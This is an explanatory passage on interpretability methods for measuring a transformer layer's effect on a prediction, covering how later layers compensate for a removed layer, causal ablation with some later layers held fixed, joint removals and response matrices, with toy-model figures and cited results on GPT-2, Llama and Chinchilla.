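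Testing this on a whole layer would require scaling its output down in steps on individual prompts and recording every later layer's projected contribution at each step, with the normaliser held fixed. If the later layers were already opposing the layer, their contributions should change with the first small reduction. If they repair the loss only when the layer is missing, their contributions should stay almost constant until little of the layer's output is left.

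## How a layer's impact depends on the layers after it

Later layers may replace a missing layer's contribution, or they may already have been counteracting it. Either way, the dispute is about which number best describes the layer's impact. Some researchers doubt that any single number can, because the same layer can look essential or irrelevant depending on which later layers' outputs are allowed to change when it is removed.

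Vaidyanathan and colleagues make this argument about network components in general, though they tested it mainly on attention heads. They borrow their method from the theory of actual causality, which deals with what caused a particular event rather than what usually causes events of that kind.

### Preemption

In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's stone would have shattered it instead. Simply comparing the two cases suggests that her throw had no effect, even though it broke the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before a backup cause can.

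Ablation compares the model's prediction with and without a layer. If a later layer supplies a token's support whenever an earlier layer fails to, removing the earlier layer doesn't reduce that support, even though the earlier layer produced it in the clean run. The result shows that the prediction survives the removal, but not which layer the prediction came from.

The theory solves this by holding some facts fixed while imagining the change. Billy's stone never actually hit the bottle. If we keep that fact and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw does have an effect. Billy's throw still has none, because Suzy's stone breaks the bottle even without it.

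### Holding later layers at their clean outputs

In a transformer, the facts to hold fixed are the outputs of later layers. The measurement adds one choice to an ordinary ablation. One first picks a set H of later layers to hold. Then, while the model reruns with the baseline b in place of the layer's output, one inserts the recorded clean output of each layer in H and lets the others recompute. With Y for the token's centred logit, the result is

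loss(H) = Y(clean) − Y(do: layer = b, layers in H = clean outputs)

This is the loss on removal when H is empty, and the direct effect with its sign reversed when H contains every later layer. These two familiar measures are the extreme cases. A layer followed by n others has 2ⁿ possible choices of H.

In the toy model, attention layer A has two later layers and so four values. The baseline here is zero:

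| Later layers held | Loss, normaliser recomputed | Loss, normaliser fixed at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.193 | 0.444 |
| Attention layer B | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| MLP layer M | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| B and M | 2.222 | 1.333 |

With the normaliser fixed, holding either B or M adds 0.444 to the loss, whether or not the other is held. With the normaliser recomputed, the size of B's response depends on the rest of the network. Holding B then adds 0.696 to the loss if M is free and 1.333 if M is held.

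The stone-throwing example fits B better than M. B acts as a backup, so holding it at its clean output is like holding fixed the fact that Billy's stone missed. M, however, writes −2 because A wrote 6. If we remove A and hold only M at its clean output, M still subtracts 2 in response to a signal that is no longer there, and the token's logit falls to the vocabulary average even though B now writes 3 toward it. Someone who regards A's output and M's partial erasure of it as one process would hold B fixed and let M change. But that requires knowing which later layers are backups, which is often disputed.

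### A reversed ranking in GPT-2 small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied this method to the name-completion task, where GPT-2 small has a group of name movers and a group of backup heads. They replaced a group's outputs with those from a prompt containing a third name, and measured how much the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell.

When all other heads could respond, the backups seemed far more important than the name movers, with a score of 0.74 against 0.14. When the researchers averaged over many choices of which later components to hold fixed, the order reversed, with the name movers scoring 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

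A pure backup, like Billy, would have scored zero in the plain ablation. The score of 0.74 suggests that these heads were already helping the right name in the clean run, so GPT-2 isn't an exact case of preemption. The name movers' higher score doesn't prove that the backups had been replacing them. Ahmad and colleagues found that much of the compensation in this task comes from a head that suppresses the right name less when the name movers' signal weakens. Holding that head at its clean output would also raise the name movers' score. The reversal does show that later components' response hid most of the name movers' contribution.

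### What averaging costs, and what it leaves open

Researchers rarely know in advance which components to hold fixed, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over the possible sets. Computing this average exactly is impractical for most layers. For example, the first of GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP layers has 23 layers after it, which gives more than 8 million possible sets for a single prompt. Sampling 100 sets for each layer would still take about 100 times as many runs as plain ablation.

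Researchers also replace components in groups, since replacing a main head together with its backup reveals an effect that replacing either alone does not. They score a component by sampling groups of the same size and comparing the average result for groups that contain it with the average for groups that don't. This can rank components, but the score doesn't measure how much a component supports the predicted token. A group without the component includes one more of the other components, so a component that does nothing can get a score below zero.

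A faster method for large models learns which groups are worth testing. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for replacing every head separately. In the two smaller models tested, it was two to eight times slower than separate replacement. It produces a ranking for a whole task, so it doesn't measure what one layer did on one prompt.

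The average also depends on how often each set is held. In the toy model, with the normaliser recomputed, weighting the four sets equally gives A a loss of 1.048. Choosing first how many layers to hold (none, one or two) and then which ones gives 1.101, and always holding exactly one gives 0.889. Other weightings could give any value from 0.193 to 2.222, and there is no basis in the model for preferring one.

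The result also depends on what counts as a component. If B were an attention layer with 12 heads and we sampled heads instead of whole layers, some but not all of B's heads would almost always be held. Using a few fixed choices, such as holding no later layers, all the later attention layers, all the later MLP layers, or both kinds, would avoid the arbitrary weights and take only four runs per layer.

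### Removing layers together

Another way to find interactions is to remove several layers at once and compare the increase in loss with the sum of the increases from removing each layer separately. If the layers don't interact, the two should be equal. If two layers can substitute for each other, removing one raises the loss slightly and removing both raises it a lot, so the joint increase is larger than the sum. If the layers work only in combination, removing either one causes most of the increase, so the joint increase is smaller than the sum.

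With the toy model's normaliser fixed at 3, removing A and B together causes a loss of 1.111, while their separate losses add up to 0.667. The difference, 0.444, is the amount B restores when only A is missing. Removing A and M together causes a loss of 0.444, and their separate losses add up to zero, so the difference is again 0.444. Joint removal therefore measures how much a later layer compensates, but it doesn't show whether that layer is a backup or an eraser.

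GPT-2 small has 276 pairs of layers and 2,024 sets of three, so even a small model needs some selection. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, tested selected groups in a model that can run some of its whole blocks twice. It has 24 blocks, and blocks 7 to 18 can each process the stream a second time with the same weights. The researchers removed only what a block added on its second pass. They measured how much this raised the average negative log-probability of the correct token over 1,800 documents, in thousandths of a nat, the unit for natural logarithms:

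| Blocks without a second pass | Joint removal | Sum of single removals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | 8.07 | 24.65 | 0.33 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 3.61 | 19.79 | 0.18 |
| 13, 14, 15 | 1.23 | 8.00 | 0.15 |
| 7, 11, 15 | 16.49 | 16.32 | 1.01 |
| 8, 12, 16 | 15.81 | 15.27 | 1.03 |

Removing the second pass of block 10, 11 or 12 alone worsened the result by 7.28, 6.86 and 5.66 respectively. Removing all three together did less damage than any single removal. The same happened inside block 8, where removing only the MLP part of the second pass worsened the result by 10.23, but removing the attention part as well reduced the damage to 9.07. Much of the damage from a single removal therefore seems to come from giving the remaining parts an input they aren't adapted to.

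Training explains some of this. The model was trained to run with no second passes, or with second passes only in the first 3, 6, 9 or 12 blocks of the range. Removing all twelve second passes returns the model to a configuration it was trained in and worsens its predictions by 13.38, whereas removing six alternating ones worsens them by 23.83. But the model never trained with a gap at blocks 10 to 12 or 13 to 15, and removing the second passes from either group together also did little harm.

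In these results, removing blocks together had a smaller effect than the sum of their single removals, the opposite of what one would expect if the blocks were backups for each other. Single removals can therefore overstate a layer's contribution as well as understate it. Zhang and colleagues caution that the ratio alone doesn't establish compensation, which would require measuring how later blocks respond. The neighbouring and spaced groups also contain different blocks, so distance may not be the reason for the difference. For example, blocks 9 and 10 are neighbours, as are blocks 10 and 11, but the joint effect was 97% of the sum for the first pair and 47% for the second. None of these tests removed a whole block, because each block's first pass stayed in place.

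*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) skipped a growing range of whole blocks in the middle of Llama2-7B and BERT-Large, and performance declined gradually on many benchmarks. If the middle blocks mostly served as backups for one another, one might expect a sudden drop once the skipped range included both a block and its backups. However, benchmark averages could hide such drops on individual prompts.

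### A matrix of responses

Instead of combining the later layers' responses into one score, one can record each of them in a matrix, with a row for each removed layer and a column for each later one. In the version that Csordás and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 70B, the entry for removed block k and later block l is

entry(k, l) = ‖clean output of l − output of l without k‖ / ‖clean output of l‖

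where the double bars denote a vector's length. An entry of 0 means that block l didn't respond, and an entry of 1 means that its output changed by as much as its own original length. The matrix needs no more runs than ordinary ablation, because skipping one block gives a whole row. For a model with 80 blocks, 80 ablated runs per prompt cover all 3,160 pairs.

Each entry in Csordás and colleagues' matrix is the largest change at any token position in any of the ten prompts. They chose the maximum because a later block might use an earlier one's output only rarely. This makes the weak responses they found in the second half of the network more convincing, since even the largest changes there were small. However, a large entry may reflect one unusual token. They present the results as heatmaps whose scale stops at 1, so the paper shows the overall pattern but gives few exact figures.

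In a second version, they skipped a block only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the changes only at later positions. Skipping blocks in the second half of the network had almost no effect at those later positions, except for a few blocks at the very top. Whether an ablation covers the whole prompt or only the last token therefore probably matters little for most blocks in the second half, but it can matter a great deal for blocks in the first half.

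A third version separates direct responses from responses that pass through other blocks. It removes block k's output from the input of each later block without passing the resulting changes on to other blocks. Some blocks responded strongly to much earlier ones. The experiment by Patrawala and colleagues covers only neighbouring blocks, but it records the direction of the response as well as its size.

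The direction of a change in a layer's output matters when attributing a prediction. Zeroing A in the toy model changes B's output from 1 to 3, a relative change of 2, and M's from −2 to 0, a relative change of 1. Yet each change restores the same 0.444 to the token's logit when the normaliser is fixed. To measure support for a token, one can fill the matrix with changes in projected contribution instead of relative changes. Each row then sums to the compensatory effect, and its entries show which later layers produced it.

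Many layer-skipping studies record only the final prediction. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted blocks and swapped neighbouring ones without retraining, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Models with more layers were more robust. Belrose and colleagues deleted one layer at a time and found that only the first was crucial, while removing any other barely worsened the predictions. Neither result shows how much the later layers' behaviour changed in response.

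*Is One Layer Enough?* studied models for tabular data rather than language. Their performance generally recovered after a middle or late layer was skipped, but not after the first was. The researchers also trained a small model of the same general type in which one layer ran six times in a row. It did almost as well as a model with six separate layers and much better than one with a single layer run once. This suggests that successive layers can do similar work, which would make it easier for later layers to compensate for a skipped one. But the repeated layer was trained to run that way, so the result doesn't mean that the layers of an ordinary model are interchangeable.

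### The case for a single score

Researchers who only want to know which layers matter most may not need any of this. If later layers restored the same share of every layer's contribution, all the losses would shrink but their order wouldn't change. The order can also survive unequal repair. Write C₁ and C₂ for two layers' projected contributions, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ for the shares that later layers restore. With the normaliser fixed and a neutral baseline, removing layer 1 costs more than removing layer 2 if

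C₁ × (1 − ρ₁) > C₂ × (1 − ρ₂)

Suppose two middle layers contribute 2 and 0.5, and later layers restore 70% and 40% of these amounts when each is removed. The net losses are 0.6 and 0.3, so the two layers rank in the same order by loss as by contribution. But removing a very late layer that contributes 1 would lose nearly the full 1, because almost no layers come after it to compensate. That layer would rank above both middle layers by loss. In Chinchilla, the restored share varied strongly with depth, so the two rankings are more likely to agree among layers at similar depths than across the whole network.

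The best evidence for single scores comes from experiments that Vaidyanathan and colleagues use to argue against such scores. They ranked the attention heads of three models on five tasks, then replaced the top-ranked heads together, in sets of one to about 25. They scored each ranking by how much performance the model lost, relative to replacing every head, and gave small sets more weight. Ranking heads by removing them one at a time scored 0.64 on average. Their method, which takes groups of heads into account, scored 0.65 with one configuration per model and 0.67 when they tuned it for each task.

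Ignoring the sign of the single scores did more harm. Ranking heads by the size of their effect, whether they helped or hurt the right answer, lowered the score from 0.64 to 0.56. Holding all the later heads fixed while learning the ranking lowered every evaluation score for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it identified heads that were more specific to the task, but removing them did less damage.

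This test favours single removals in one respect, because it lets the remaining heads respond freely, as a plain ablation does. It also doesn't check the order within a set, so a set that contains both the name movers and their backups scores the same whichever group ranks higher. The scores are averaged over many prompts and measure heads rather than whole layers. A ranking can therefore pass this test and still put two layers in the wrong order for a particular prompt.
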